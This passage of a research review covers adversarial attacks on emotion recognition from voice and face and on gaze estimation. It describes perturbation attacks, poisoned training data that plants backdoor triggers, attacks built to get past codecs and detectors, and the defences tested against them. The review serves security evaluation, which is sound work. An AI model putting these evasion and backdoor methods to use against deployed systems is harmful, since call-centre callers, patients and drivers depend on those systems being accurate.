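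Latif and colleagues also tried three defences. Adding random noise to the training data helped least. Adversarial training lowered the error by about 10 percentage points, according to Facchinetti and colleagues. A generative adversarial network worked best. It consists of two networks, one that learns to produce realistic data and another that learns to distinguish it from real data. Here the first network learned to remove the noise added in the attack from the speech features before the emotion model processed them. The error fell to 35–38% on FAU-AIBO and 46–49% on IEMOCAP, within a few points of the rates without an attack.

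The size of this improvement is unclear because the paper gives the undefended error for café noise on FAU-AIBO as 56.87% in one table and 68.82% in another. More importantly, Latif and colleagues trained the clean-up network on the same three noises they used in the attack. They acknowledge that the method requires knowing the exact type of attack in advance. An attacker could switch to traffic noise, which the network was not trained to remove.

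Facchinetti and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Ren and colleagues, who tested adversarial training on spectrograms. Ren's group attacked three image-style networks with the fast gradient sign method. As the perturbation grew, average recall (the share of each emotion's recordings that a model labels correctly, averaged over the emotions) fell from 0.8 to 0.2. Ordinary adversarial training improved performance on unaltered speech compared with conventional training, which is unusual for adversarial training. A variant based on similarity protected better against attacks.

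### Seven attacks in three languages

Facchinetti and colleagues made the broadest comparison of attack methods among these studies. They trained separate versions of the convolutional and LSTM network described earlier on acted speech in German (the EmoDB corpus, ten actors), Italian (EMOVO, six actors) and English (RAVDESS, 24 actors). They cut or repeated each recording to make it three seconds long, so each spectrogram had 128 frequency bands and 261 time steps, or 33,408 cells.

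To keep the comparison simple, the experiment used only five emotions from each corpus and excluded anger from all three. In German, for example, the model classified speech as bored, neutral, happy, sad or disgusted. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about anger, the emotion that call centres most want to detect.

Without an attack, the models reached an accuracy of 0.909 in German, 0.872 in Italian and 0.911 in English, where guessing would give about 0.2. These scores are probably too high, because Facchinetti and colleagues split the recordings at random into training and test sets, so the same actors spoke in both. They also seem to have made sped-up, slowed-down and pitch-shifted copies of each recording before the split. If so, a test clip could have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

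They then ran seven attacks, counting any wrong label as a success. The table shows the accuracy under the most damaging setting of each attack.

| Attack | How it works | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.909 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| Fast gradient sign method | One step in the direction that raises the loss | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.146 |
| Basic iterative method | Many small steps of the same kind | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
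| DeepFool | Repeated steps towards the nearest change of label | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.052 |
| Jacobian saliency map | Changes to the few most influential cells | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Carlini and Wagner | A search for the smallest change that alters the label | 0.069 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| PixelAttack (black-box) | Trial and error on at most ten cells | 0.547 | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| BoundaryAttack (black-box) | Starts from a heavily altered clip with a wrong label and moves back towards the original | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.204 |

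Every white-box attack reduced the model's accuracy to below 15%, which is worse than guessing, but the attacks changed the spectrograms by very different amounts. Facchinetti and colleagues had standardised the spectrograms, so a change of 1 corresponds to about one standard deviation of the cell values. DeepFool changed the average cell by between 1.1 and 1.9, which is a large change. The Carlini and Wagner attack changed it by only 0.03 to 0.05 for a similar result, but took thousands of times longer.

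The saliency-map attack did the most damage, though its average change per cell was only 0.002 to 0.003. If each altered cell moved by a single step of 1, the attack altered about 70 to 100 of the 33,408 cells. PixelAttack altered at most ten cells and still made the English model wrong two-thirds of the time.

BoundaryAttack is the most relevant to an outsider because it uses only the labels that the model returns. In German it did more damage than four of the five white-box attacks. To compensate for not knowing the model's internals, it made much larger changes, averaging 0.76 per cell in German and 1.31 in English. It also needs a label for every attempt, which a caller who learns only how long they waited would struggle to get.

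Average accuracy under the white-box attacks was almost the same in the three languages, at 0.063 in German, 0.067 in English and 0.068 in Italian. Facchinetti and colleagues suggest that English is slightly more susceptible and Italian slightly more resistant, but the corpora also differ in size, actors and choice of emotions, any of which could explain a gap of half a percentage point.

The differences between the sexes are just as slight. White-box attacks lowered accuracy more for male speech in 9 of 15 comparisons. A fair coin would land heads at least nine times in 15 tosses about 30% of the time, so this is no evidence of a real difference. Only PixelAttack produced wide gaps. In English, accuracy under this attack was 0.419 for female speech and 0.225 for male speech, but in Italian it was higher for male speech, at 0.389 against 0.339.

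The attacks required little computing power; the basic iterative method processed the whole English test set in 51 seconds on one workstation. Training on altered copies of each recording, with the pitch changed by up to three semitones and the speed by up to a quarter, did not protect the models.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the attacks changed spectrograms, but a caller can only change sound. Each column of the spectrogram covers 23 milliseconds and starts 11.5 milliseconds after the previous one, so neighbouring columns share half their sound. Gong and Poellabauer point out that this overlap makes neighbouring values depend on one another, so it is difficult to rebuild a waveform from an altered spectrogram. A change to one isolated cell may not correspond to any possible sound. The saliency-map attack and PixelAttack rely on such changes, so their results probably transfer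 least to real audio. Facchinetti and colleagues turned some attacked spectrograms back into sound and found that a listener could usually recognise them by a drop in volume.

### Speech foundation models

Developers now often start from a speech foundation model, a large network that has learned general features of speech from many hours of unlabelled recordings. They leave this network unchanged and train only a small classifier on top. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, attacked three such models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, on four tasks: recognising four emotions in IEMOCAP, spotting keywords, identifying a speaker's intention and identifying the speaker.

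They altered the waveform itself and limited the perturbation δ relative to the speech x:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−30/20)

The limit is a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, so the perturbation may have at most about 3.2% of the amplitude of the speech, or a thousandth of its energy. Mousavi and colleagues note that a listener may still hear the change, because audibility also depends on where in the sound the energy falls.

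They ran four white-box attacks on every recording. One is a strong general-purpose attack that raises the classification loss, two were designed with knowledge of the defence, and the fourth shapes the perturbation so that the speech masks it. A recording counted as correctly classified only if its label survived all four. If two attacks each fooled a different 50 of 100 recordings, this per-example measure would give a robust accuracy of 0%, while an average over the attacks would give 50%. The stricter measure is the right one for security because an attacker can choose whichever attack works.

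| Model | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 67.5% | 0.8% | 64.0% | 29.6% |
| HuBERT | 68.9% | 0.9% | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| WavLM | 71.2% | 1.3% | 67.7% | 34.0% |

Without a defence, the attacks reduced emotion recognition accuracy to about 1%, so large-scale pretraining gave these models almost no protection against an attacker who knows the whole system.

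The defence starts from a simple geometrical condition. The network turns each recording into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one for each emotion. If an attack moves the point by less than its distance to the nearest boundary, the label cannot change:

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ < m(x)

Here z is the position of the point and m is its distance to the boundary. A developer can therefore reduce the point's movement or increase its distance to the boundary, and Mousavi and colleagues did both.

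In the first stage, they trained the foundation model on 100 hours of unlabelled speech so that attacks would change its internal representations as little as possible. The later classifier uses a weighted average of the model's layers, but the weights are not known at this stage. Because a weighted average cannot move further than the layer that moves most, they concentrated on the layers that moved most. On Wav2Vec2, emotion accuracy under attack was 26.5% when they stabilised all the layers, compared with 9.8% when they stabilised only the last one.

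The researchers also penalised changes to the representation of unaltered speech. Without this penalty, attacks shifted the representations 93% less than in the ordinary model, but accuracy on unaltered speech fell by about 21 percentage points on average over the four tasks. A network that represents every recording in nearly the same way is very stable, but it is of little use because it can barely tell recordings apart.

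The second stage left the foundation model unchanged and adjusted the classifier to push its decision boundaries away from the training examples. This raised emotion recognition accuracy under attack by another 2.5 to 3.6 points.

The average gain over all models and tasks was 50.4 points, but for emotion it was only 29 to 33. A model that always answered with the most common of the four emotions would be right at least 25% of the time, even under attack, because no perturbation could change its answer. The defended models beat that baseline by at most 5 to 9 points. Full adversarial training of Wav2Vec2 on the emotion task reached 38.7% and took 10.7 GPU hours per task. The new method takes 18.9 hours once, then about 20 minutes per task.

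Since two of the four attacks took the defence into account, this is a better test than most, but 29.6% to 34.0% is still an upper limit.

### Backdoors from synthetic speech

An attacker with access to the training data can plant a backdoor instead of computing a perturbation for each recording. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used a text-to-speech program to synthesise a snippet of neutral speech a tenth as long as the average utterance. They added it about four-fifths of the way through some of the training recordings, relabelled those recordings "angry" and trained the model as usual. They wanted the trained model to label any recording that contained the snippet as angry.

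They tested four pretrained speech models on four corpora and poisoned between 10% and 100% of the training data. The abstract describes success at "low poisoning ratios", but the main comparison across corpora uses 60%. At that level, the trigger produced the label "angry" in 96% of Arabic test recordings, 79% of English, 75% of French and 47% of Mandarin. These figures are averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's table. The averages in the paper's text are a few points higher for three of the corpora. In the more detailed English results, the attack's success rate on one model passed roughly 80% when 40% of the data was poisoned. WavLM was the most resistant model.

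These rates include recordings that were already angry. The Arabic corpus has only three emotions, so a model without a backdoor might label about a third of its recordings angry anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a French test with seven emotions, the backdoored model labeled triggered recordings correctly only 2% of the time, averaged over the emotions. If the trigger had reliably produced "angry", the model would have labeled the recordings of real anger correctly, and they alone would have brought that average to about 14%. In this test, the trigger seems to have disrupted the model's labels more than it pushed them toward "angry".

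On recordings without the trigger, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 84.6% on average at poisoning levels up to 60%. In the worst case, one English model's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.6%. When Huang and colleagues poisoned all the English data, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, but accuracy on recordings without the trigger fell to between 22% and 29%, which any routine test would reveal.

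The attack can still be easy to notice even when accuracy falls only slightly. Suppose a corpus has six equally common emotions, so 17% of its recordings are labelled "angry". If an attacker poisons 60% of all recordings at random, that share rises to 67%, which a developer would see by counting the labels. Huang and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible but report no listening test, and they tried no defence. Their results therefore apply mainly to an attacker who supplies or labels most of a dataset. Assessing the more worrying attacker, who slips a few hundred recordings into a large dataset, would require tests at poisoning rates of 1% or less, but the lowest rate tested was 10%.

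### Codecs, rooms and background noise

An attacker who cannot access the digital file has to send the perturbation through the same channel as the speech. On a telephone call, this channel includes background noise, room acoustics and a codec (the software that compresses speech for transmission).

Drowning out a well-aimed perturbation would take far more background noise than a comparison of loudness suggests. In the linear example given earlier, the attack moved the score by 0.5, while random noise of the same size typically moved it by 0.016. Noise with ten times the energy has about 3.2 times the amplitude, so it would typically move the score by 0.05. The attack would still shift the score by 0.5, because the noise adds to the perturbation without cancelling it. Real networks are not linear, however, and noise can also make an emotion model fail without any attacker, as Latif and colleagues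 found.

Echoes weaken the attack more. A room adds delayed and filtered copies of a sound to the original, so a perturbation whose signs matched those of the model's weights arrives partly misaligned with them, and its effects begin to cancel as those of random noise do. An attacker can respond by computing a perturbation that works on average over many simulated rooms. Echoes can also help an attacker. TrojanRoom, an earlier attack on speech systems that Huang and colleagues cite, used a room's echo as the trigger for a backdoor.

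Codecs discard detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, which might include the perturbation. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested this on speech recognition in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, so their results bear on emotion only by analogy. A perturbation of at most 0.001 on a waveform with a peak of 1 raised the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) of Whisper, a widely used transcription model, from 5% to 38%. Random noise of the same size had no measurable effect.

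Passing the attacked speech through a codec before transcription undid much of the attack's effect. The error rate fell to about 19% with the conventional codecs MP3 and Opus, and to between 9% and 11% with three neural codecs, which use trained networks to compress sound. With a second transcription model, Opus and MP3 raised the error rate, which was 10% after the attack alone and 17% after the attack followed by Opus. Prescott and colleagues had set the conventional codecs to data rates much lower than an ordinary internet call uses, and at those rates the compression itself garbles speech.

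In those tests the attacker did not know about the codec. Prescott and colleagues then let the attack take it into account, which is difficult with a neural codec because it replaces each piece of the signal with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The standard remedy is to compute the gradient as if the codec passed the sound through unchanged. With this remedy and a perturbation of up to 0.005, Whisper's error rate was 59% when the audio passed through MP3, 22% through Opus and only 7% through the neural codecs, which thus appeared to be a strong defence.

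The appearance was misleading. Prescott and colleagues wrote a better attack in which each piece becomes a blend of codebook entries, weighted by

w_j ∝ exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ)

where r is the piece of signal, e_j is an entry, and τ controls how evenly the weight is spread. The attack lowers τ step by step until the blend comes close to the single nearest entry. This gives a usable gradient, and the attack did substantially more damage than the standard one at most codec settings. Medium compression had seemed the safest choice against an attacker who ignored the codec, and that advantage largely disappeared.

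A telephone codec would probably weaken a perturbation against an emotion model if the attacker had computed it without accounting for the codec. It would probably protect much less against an attacker who had a copy of the codec, which would be easy to get because common codecs are public. Compression may also blur the cues an emotion model relies on, even when the words stay intelligible, and so cause errors on honest callers.

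### Detecting attacked audio

If developers cannot make a model resist attacks, they might still flag attacked recordings for a person to check. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) tried this with WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They too worked on speech recognition, and name emotion recognition as a task for future work.

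Their signal is local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one looks further out from a point. Among points spread along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, and the dimensionality is 1. Among points spread over a sheet it quadruples the number, and the dimensionality is 2. With the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

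LID = −[ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k − 1. Unaltered speech tends to occupy a compact region inside the network, where few directions of variation are available. An attack pushes a recording out of that region, and the estimate rises. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues computed it at each of 12 layers for 918 utterances and trained a simple classifier on the 12 numbers to separate attacked speech from speech with ordinary noise.

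When the perturbation was as loud as the speech, the classifier could catch 95% of attacked recordings with almost no false alarms. At 30 decibels, the level that Mousavi and colleagues used, the false-alarm rate with WavLM was close to zero against one attack and 43% against the other. With wav2vec 2.0, it was 5% against one and 62% against the other.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues observe that many of these faint attacks barely affected the transcription, so missing them would do little harm, but the same is not true for emotion recognition. At 30 decibels, the two attacks on WavLM raised its word error rate by only 8 and 14 percentage points, whereas the attacks by Mousavi and colleagues at the same level reduced the emotion accuracy of a larger WavLM to 1.3%. The models and attacks differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that an attacker has to change many words to ruin a transcript,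 but only one label to change an emotion model's output for the whole recording.

Ordinary sounds also raise the average dimensionality. With wav2vec 2.0 and noise 10 decibels below the speech, babble from many voices raised it by 4.15 and a single competing talker by 4.74, compared with 3.06 for the milder of the two attacks. An alarm based on the average alone would therefore flag people calling from a busy café before it flagged the attacker. The classifier does better because it uses the pattern across the layers. Even faint attacks tend to have a noticeable effect in the early layers, whereas faint babble looks almost like clean speech.

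Because attacks are likely to be rare, even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls carry a perturbation. A detector that catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag nine or ten attacked calls and about 500 unaltered ones. With a false-alarm rate of 43%, it would flag nearly 4,300 unaltered calls, more than any call centre would check. The attackers in this test also did not try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could search for perturbations that change the label while keeping the dimensionality low.

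### From recordings to callers

Most of the recordings in these experiments come from actors, which could make real systems look either safer or more vulnerable than they are. Acted emotions tend to be clear, so the recordings should lie far from the boundaries between emotions. Spontaneous emotion is often mixed or faint, so those recordings would lie closer to a boundary and a smaller perturbation would move them across it. Huang and colleagues' only natural corpus, in Arabic, was the most vulnerable to their backdoor, but it also had the fewest emotions, so the comparison doesn't establish whether natural speech is more vulnerable.

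All the attacks except the backdoor were non-targeted, but an attacker in a call centre usually needs a particular label. A perturbation that turns "sad" into "happy" lowers accuracy but doesn't help a caller who wants to be classified as angry. The drop in accuracy to about 1% in the foundation-model study therefore overstates how often an attacker would get the action they wanted, although an attacker with full knowledge of the model could target a chosen label instead.

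The larger difference is that the researchers in the perturbation experiments had the whole recording before they altered it and could feed the result straight to the model. A live caller has neither advantage. Someone who can edit a file before a model processes it, such as the relative in the custody dispute, is best placed to repeat the experiments.

None of these experiments attacked a commercial emotion product, where the model may be secret and an attacker may see no result except a shorter wait. Secrecy offers less protection than it used to, because Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM are public, and Mousavi and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations computed on one pretrained speech model also fooled others. If a vendor has built its product on one of these models, an attacker can download the same model, add a classifier trained on public recordings, and test attacks on that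 copy without making a call.

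## Laboratory experiments on face and gaze models

A neural network processes a photograph of a face as a grid of numbers, much like a spectrogram, so the gradient attacks used on voice models work on face models with little change. But most of the visible evidence of an expression lies in a few small areas of the face, which people can move at will or cover with ordinary objects.

### Which parts of the face matter

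An expression classifier finds the face in a picture, crops and aligns it, and shrinks it to a standard size such as 224 by 224 pixels. A network then scores each emotion using the features that separated the labels in training, mostly the shape of the eyes and mouth. The corners of the mouth turn up in a happy face, turn down in a sad one and stay level in a neutral one.

Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gaps*, taught a network the structure of faces by training it to fill in hidden parts of 1.2 million photographs. The network could usually restore the expression when 75% of a picture was hidden, but at 90% it tended to restore angry faces as neutral, presumably because too little of the eyes and mouth remained.

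They then tested where in the image an attack does the most damage. Grad-CAM, a method that maps how much each area of an image contributes to the model's answer, highlighted mainly the eyes and mouth. They applied the fast gradient sign method to those areas alone, and separately to the rest of the image. The table shows the model's accuracy on three collections of faces at the smallest and largest step sizes they tried.

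| Dataset | No attack | Eyes and mouth, ε = 0.02 | Rest of image, ε = 0.02 | Eyes and mouth, ε = 0.10 | Rest of image, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 88.2% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 35.9% |
| FERPlus | 85.8% | 33.8% | 46.5% | 21.1% | 34.0% |
| AffectNet (seven emotions) | 65.4% | 43.1% | 49.8% | 30.9% | 38.6% |

At the smaller step, attacking the eyes and mouth lowered the RAF-DB model's accuracy by 56 percentage points, and attacking everything else lowered it by 41. The linear model described earlier, in which the score shifts by ε·m·n, may explain why both attacks worked. The average weight m is large around the eyes and mouth. Elsewhere the weights are smaller, but an attacker may have many more pixels to change, so n is larger. The comparison does not correct for area, so the damage per altered pixel could differ far more than the table suggests.

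A developer who protected only the eyes and mouth would therefore leave most of the weakness in place. The test was also mild, since it used a single gradient step. A step five times as large lowered accuracy on RAF-DB by only another 9 to 11 points, and many small steps would probably have lowered it more.

### Training a driver-emotion model to attend to landmarks

If the eyes and mouth carry the expression, focusing a network on them might keep misleading changes elsewhere from affecting its output. *SRED* (Rubaiyat, 2025), a thesis on emotion detection for driver assistance, tested this approach with three networks (ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0) and three datasets: KMU-FED, which shows drivers; KDEF, a set of posed portraits; and FER2013, a large set of faces from the web. Rubaiyat trained the networks with and without attention guidance, then attacked them with the fast gradient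 sign method and two methods that take repeated small steps.

Attacks computed on one attention-guided model were especially damaging to others trained similarly. *SRED* highlights an example in which MobileNetV2's accuracy on KDEF fell from 74.11% to 7.77%, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among KDEF's seven expressions.

This result shows that attention guidance alone does not make a network robust. Determining whether the guidance helped or hurt would require measuring the same network's accuracy under the same attack after standard training. A plausible explanation for the strong transfer is that guidance makes different models rely on the same small areas, so a perturbation that misleads one also misleads the others.

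The accuracy before the attack was also modest. *A Hybrid Model for Driver Emotion Detection Using Feature Fusion Approach* (Sukhavasi, Sukhavasi and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracies of 98.57% on KDEF and 98.64% on KMU-FED for a system that combined a neural network with an older type of classifier. A carmaker comparing suppliers would also need to ask for accuracy under attack.

### A classifier built from an image generator

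Most expression classifiers map an image directly to scores. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text by removing noise step by step.

Their classifier, EmoDC, adds random noise to a compressed version of the face. It then predicts that noise seven times, each time with a different text description, such as a photo of a disgusted facial expression. The description that gives the most accurate prediction supplies the label:

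label = the c that minimises the average of ‖η̂(x_t, t, c) − η‖²

Here η is the noise, x_t is the noisy face at noise level t, c is the description and η̂ is the model's prediction. Ordinary training only makes predictions with the right description more accurate, while Dong and colleagues also made predictions with wrong descriptions less accurate. In their best version, training continues until a wrong description gives an error at least 1% larger than the right one. With 100 noise levels per image, this raised accuracy on RAF-DB from 83.67% to 90.12%.

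The robustness test compared three leading conventional models with the classifier, which used only one noise level. Square and Pixle are black-box attacks that change parts of the image by trial and error, and APGD is a white-box gradient attack. The last column gives the processing time on a high-end desktop graphics card.

| Classifier | No attack | Square | Pixle | APGD | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
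| APViT | 92.0% | 69.6% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 7.8 ms |
| POSTER | 92.1% | 71.2% | 69.8% | 33.8% | 14.7 ms |
| POSTER++ | 92.2% | 71.1% | 72.5% | 26.1% | 5.2 ms |
| EmoDC, best version | 89.2% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 72.3% | 29.5 ms |

The new classifier lost about three points of accuracy on unaltered faces but was more than twice as accurate as its nearest rival under the gradient attack. Dong and colleagues argue that a generative model has to account for the whole image, so it relies less on shortcuts that an attacker can exploit.

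However, the attacks came from a standard software library, and Dong and colleagues report no adaptive attacks, meaning ones designed for their classifier. The classifier's random noise is an obvious target for such an attack. If the classifier draws new noise each time, the gradient also changes, so an ordinary attack follows a direction that may be wrong for the next draw. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many draws and might push the accuracy well below the figures in the table.

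The attacks were also small. Dong and colleagues limited APGD to a total (Euclidean) change of 0.5. A 256-by-256-pixel image in three colours has 196,608 values. If those values run from 0 to 1, spreading the change evenly would alter each by about 0.001, less than a third of one brightness level in an ordinary digital picture. Changing every value by 0.02, the smallest step in Song and colleagues' test, would give a total of about 8.9. EmoDC still lost 17 points to APGD, so it might lose far more to a larger attack. The Square attack was also tightly limited, to 50 queries per image.

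The results on ordinary image faults are more directly useful. With the heaviest random noise, EmoDC kept 84.2% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the best conventional model. Its advantage on blurred images was small, and at the heaviest blur the version in the table scored 76.5%, below POSTER's 78.1%.

It can process 34 images a second on that graphics card, or seven when averaging over ten noise levels. A car's computer is likely to be slower, so the better protection from averaging would compete with the car's other software for computing time.

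### Backdoors in gaze estimation

A driver monitoring system must detect where the driver is looking as well as whether the eyes are open. A gaze estimation model takes a picture of the face and estimates the direction of gaze, usually as two angles. Its error is the angle between the estimated direction and the true one.

Gaze data is expensive to collect, so developers often use public datasets or models that others have trained. An attacker who supplies either can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and changing their labels to a chosen direction, such as straight ahead. The trained model then outputs that direction whenever the trigger appears, regardless of where the person is looking.

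Du, Jia and Liu (2025), in *SecureGaze*, developed what they describe as the first defence against such backdoors. They explain why defences for classifiers fail on gaze models. Many of those defences take each label in turn and search for a small change that makes the model give every input that label. If one label needs an unusually small change, the model probably has a backdoor. An emotion classifier with seven labels needs seven searches, but a gaze model can return infinitely many directions. Dividing the range of directions into cells would help only a little, because a range of 60 by 40 degrees has 2,400 one-degree cells. At 12 minutes per search, the time SecureGaze takes, checking them all would take 20 days.

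Other defences look for a few compromised neurons and remove them. This can work on a classifier, which picks the label with the highest score, because a trigger acting on a few neurons can raise the score for "alert" above the others, whatever the remaining neurons do. A gaze model adds up contributions from all its neurons, so a trigger that added ten degrees would shift every predicted gaze by ten degrees, and the predictions would still differ from face to face. To make the model predict the same direction for every face, the trigger must change the combined effect of all the neurons, which leaves no small group to remove.

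Du and colleagues turned this agreement into a detector. They train a small network to alter pictures and look for the smallest alteration x' of each picture x that makes the model G return nearly the same direction for everyone:

minimise λ₁·Var[G(x')] + λ₂·R + |x' − x|

Var is the variance of the reported directions, and the last term is the average size of the alteration. R compares how much the directions of the model's internal features vary with and without the alteration. In four backdoored models, the trigger reduced this variation to 3–5% of its normal level. A plain search tended to scramble the eyes, which also makes the reported directions agree, so Du and colleagues restricted changes in the areas the model is most sensitive to. If a very small alteration is enough to make the directions agree, they classify the model as backdoored. They then retrain it briefly on altered pictures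 with the correct directions.

The table gives the average error from the true gaze direction, in degrees, on pictures that contain the trigger. MPIIFaceGaze shows 15 people using laptops, and GazeCapture shows more than 1,450 people using phones.

| Trigger | MPIIFaceGaze, before | MPIIFaceGaze, after | GazeCapture, before | GazeCapture, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch (BadNets) | 14.8° | 3.6° | 20.0° | 3.7° |
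| Red patch, only on pictures with gaze near the target (Clean Label) | 15.4° | 2.5° | 9.9° | 3.2° |
| Pattern that varies between pictures (IADA) | 14.4° | 3.5° | 10.6° | 3.8° |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 15.9° | 3.3° | 9.6° | 3.7° |
| Invisible noise (IBA) | 14.4° | 4.1° | 19.4° | 3.9° |

The defence greatly reduced the error in every case. On XGaze, a dataset with a wider range of head positions, the error fell from 44.5° to 3.0°. The errors before the defence mainly reflect how far the attacker's chosen direction was from where people were looking, so a 20° error does not mean a backdoor is twice as reliable as one with a 10° error. For a driver, a 15° error is about 19 cm on a surface 70 cm from the eyes, enough to confuse a phone mounted beside the instruments with the instruments.

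SecureGaze also detected backdoored models well, finding all 20 in nine of the ten combinations in the table and 19 in the other. It wrongly flagged 3 of 20 clean models on one dataset and 2 of 20 on the other. These false alarms matter less than they would in a detector that checks every call, because a developer runs this check once before release and retraining takes less than two minutes.

Only one trigger was physical, a piece of white tape worn on the face. Du and colleagues trained a model on pictures with a digital white square, then asked four people to wear the tape and follow a target around the corners of a desktop monitor. With the tape on, the model's gaze estimates were within 1° to 2° of the centre, the direction chosen by the attacker. Without it, they were 10° to 19° from the centre, as they should have been. After the defence, the estimates with the tape on were 8° to 17°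 from the centre. This suggests the tape had largely stopped working, although these figures measure distance from the attacker's chosen direction, not error from the true gaze.

Du and colleagues suggest that glasses or face masks could also serve as triggers, which would look far less odd in a car than tape. They didn't test their defence against either. A face mask may be harder to detect, because their detector looks for small alterations and, they acknowledge, may be less effective against large triggers.

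Du and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the backdoor to hide the variation that the detector measures. In the stronger version, SecureGaze's accuracy in classifying models fell from 92.5% to 67.5%, which implies that it missed about half of the backdoored ones. Du and colleagues consider this attack ineffective because the reported gaze directions were almost 11° from the attacker's target on average. But they were also 12.8° from the true gaze, compared with 16.0° for the original attack. The adaptive attack therefore remains nearly as useful to an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong, though it loses most of its benefit for one who needs the model to report "straight ahead".

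### Perturbations that help the person being measured

The same mathematics can help people whose faces a recogniser misreads. Some people with motor impairments control a phone or computer with facial gestures, but the software expects standard movements, and theirs may be faint or lopsided. *AdaptaFace* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by altering the picture, without changing the recogniser or requiring the person to move differently.

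The user first records a comfortable gesture, and the system links it to a movement that the recogniser already knows, such as raising the corners of the lips. When the camera later picks up the gesture, the system computes a perturbation

δ* = the δ that minimises L(f(x + δ), y*), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

where f is a model of the recogniser and y* is the linked movement. It adds the perturbation to the frame and passes the result on. This is a targeted attack in every technical respect, running on live video with a delay of less than 80 milliseconds per frame.

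Sixteen people with motor impairments tried four tasks, such as clicking and zooming, with and without the system. They completed 59.7% of actions without it and 90.5% with it, and their workload rating fell from 5.61 to 4.21. Completion rose most, from 27.9% to 82.4%, in a mode where people chose their own gestures and the target movement was fixed in advance.

The figures do not isolate the effect of the perturbation. The system had to recognise each gesture before it could alter the frame, and an application could in principle act on that recognition directly. Zhang and colleagues accept this and intend their method for applications with a fixed recogniser and fixed commands. The same model computed and scored the perturbations.

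Perturbations computed on one recogniser lost most of their effect when tested on another. For movements that should have registered, the success rate rose only from 24.1% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 32.4% to 75.9% when the same recogniser was used for both steps. For movements absent from the face, it rose from 3.7% to 4.3% across recognisers, compared with 2.2% to 52.5% on the same one.

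This result may differ from the strong transfer in SRED because the attacks had different goals and target models. SRED counted any wrong label as a success and used models with similar training, whereas AdaptaFace required a specific label from a model of another family. An attacker who only wants to make an expression score wrong may therefore manage with a similar model, but one who wants the label "calm" will probably need the actual model or a close copy.

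AdaptaFace recognises facial movements rather than emotions, but expression software can use the same movements as evidence of emotion. A recogniser trained to resist small perturbations, or a filter that rejects altered frames, would block AdaptaFace as well as attacks. An operator who adds either defence should give people with unusual facial movements another way to use the service.

### From stored pictures to a video consultation or a car

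All the computed perturbations on faces in these experiments were digital, made by changing pixel values after a camera had captured the image. The spectacles described earlier, whose computed pattern fooled a face recognition system, suggest that a wearable version for expressions is possible, but a pattern that changes which person a system recognises might not change which emotion it detects. The white tape worked on a real face, but only because the attacker had already tampered with the model's training.

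Systems that use depth sensors are also vulnerable. In *ε-Mesh Attack*, Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues (2024) attacked models that read expressions from three-dimensional scans. They moved thousands of points slightly along the surface of the scanned face, and accuracy fell from 61–99% to about 7% or less. This was also a white-box attack on files, and a person could not move their skin precisely enough to reproduce it.

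Digital attacks apply most directly to video consultations, because software on the patient's own phone or laptop can change every frame before the clinic receives it. AdaptaFace shows that this can be done fast enough for a live call. The attacker still needs a good copy of the clinic's model. Video compression might remove part of the perturbation, as audio codecs did with attacks on speech recognition, unless the attacker accounts for it. The percentages in the tables do not apply to video calls, since they describe single, cropped photographs, whereas a patient who wants to seem well must make the model give one particular label for most of the call.

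A car's camera and computer form one sealed system. A driver would have to open it to alter the frames, so changing the scene in front of the lens is easier. Of these experiments, only the tape test resembles that, and it took place at a desk. Ordinary cabin conditions are a more immediate problem. In *FedMultiEmo*, Gül, Nadig and colleagues (2025) cite poor lighting and covered faces as reasons why camera-based emotion recognition fails in vehicles, which is one argument for combining cameras with other sensors. Tests in real cabins, including fake faces shown to production cars and Euro NCAP's occlusion tests, provide better evidence on cars.

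A carmaker that buys a gaze model or trains one on public data takes the same risk of a backdoor as the developers Du and colleagues describe, whatever camera it uses. To exploit a backdoor that someone else planted, a driver would only need to learn which object triggers it.

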